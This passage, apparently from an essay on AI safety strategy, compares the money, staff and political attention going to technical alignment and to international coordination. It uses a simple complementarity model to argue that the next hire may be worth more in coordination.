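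International coordination seems to get a small share of the funding. The Astralis Foundation, which funds international cooperation, AI safety work in Asia and governance in Europe, planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. That is about 5% of the total, and only some of it pays for work on relations between countries. Other donors also pay for such work. Jaan Tallinn, who helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists speed limits and off switches among his priorities. Manifund doesn't divide its total between alignment and coordination, so the true share could be well above or below 5%.

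These totals also leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Governments also pay diplomats, but few diplomats work on AI full time.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best recent count of staff, estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Most of the 500 work on domestic or European policy or on general research. The listed organisations that focus mainly on international governance or contacts between China and the West, such as the Simon Institute, the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI, have about 30 to 50 staff in total, depending on whether one includes two Chinese bodies with 15 staff. This is a low estimate because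 larger institutes also do some international work.

The other figures are also rough, drawn partly from team pages and partly from guesswork. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* inferred from past revisions that it might miss a third to a half of technical staff. In another discussion, its author accepted that some of the non-technical numbers might be too high. Both corrections would widen the gap between alignment and international coordination.

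### What can move between them?

Money is the easiest of the three to redirect, and it may soon be less scarce. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, asks how the field would handle a sudden inflow, and cites an estimate that donors could soon have $37–100 billion a year to spend on all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would equal everything that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Donors with that much money would rarely have to choose between a good alignment project and a good diplomatic one, and would have more trouble finding enough of either.

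Some money can't be moved freely, though. According to Manifund, Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This may help its grantees seem independent in Beijing and Brussels, but it rules out donations from many of the people who have become rich from AI. An alignment laboratory can usually accept such donations with less embarrassment.

People are harder to move between the two efforts. An engineer who tests models for deception could learn to build verification tools fairly quickly, and would be useful to both. But the engineer would probably make a poor negotiator, and a former ambassador would be little help with a training run. An organisation can change direction, as MIRI did, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten technical staff there until 2024 and only five people in advocacy since then. Hiring new people for coordination may be easier than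 retraining alignment researchers.

Political attention doesn't compete with alignment research in the same way. A president can spend a month negotiating with China without taking an hour from any researcher. But reaching an agreement does compete for the president's time with protecting a lead over China. Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, and the time officials spend finding smugglers is time they can't spend designing joint inspections. Amodei wants the government to do both, which is possible, but each new restriction makes it harder to convince China that Washington is negotiating sincerely.

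### Why complements can deserve unequal shares

Even if alignment and coordination strengthen each other, they don't need equal budgets, just as a car needs both an engine and a steering wheel but the engine costs more.

Let x be the number of people who work on alignment and y the number who work on international coordination. Suppose that a good outcome requires both, and that its probability is

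P = k·x^α·y^β,

where k is a constant, and α and β measure how much each effort's chance of success depends on its staff. The efforts are complements under this formula. The best split of a fixed number of people is x/y = α/β. If α and β are equal, each effort should get half. If agreements depend mainly on crises and elections that no amount of staff can control, β is small and coordination should get much less.

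If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, doubling the alignment staff raises the chance of success by 41%, while doubling the coordination staff raises it by only 7%. Alignment should then get five times as many people as coordination. But with 600 people in alignment and 50 in coordination, it has 12 times as many. One more person is therefore worth 2.4 times as much in coordination as in alignment, since (0.1/50)/(0.5/600) = 2.4. Coordination is the better place for the next hire, despite being less productive, because so few people work on it.

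Nobody has measured α or β, and the formula treats all staff as equally good. People who favour the current split can defend it by arguing that α is 12 times β. If α is 0.5, doubling the coordination staff would then improve the chance of success by only about 3%. That could be true, since two presidents can ignore all the advice the field gives them, but people who make this argument should be ready to justify it.

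The neglected effort also loses its advantage once it has enough people. In the example with β at 0.1, adding about 70 people to coordination would bring it to 120 and restore the balance. After that, five of every six new staff should go to alignment.
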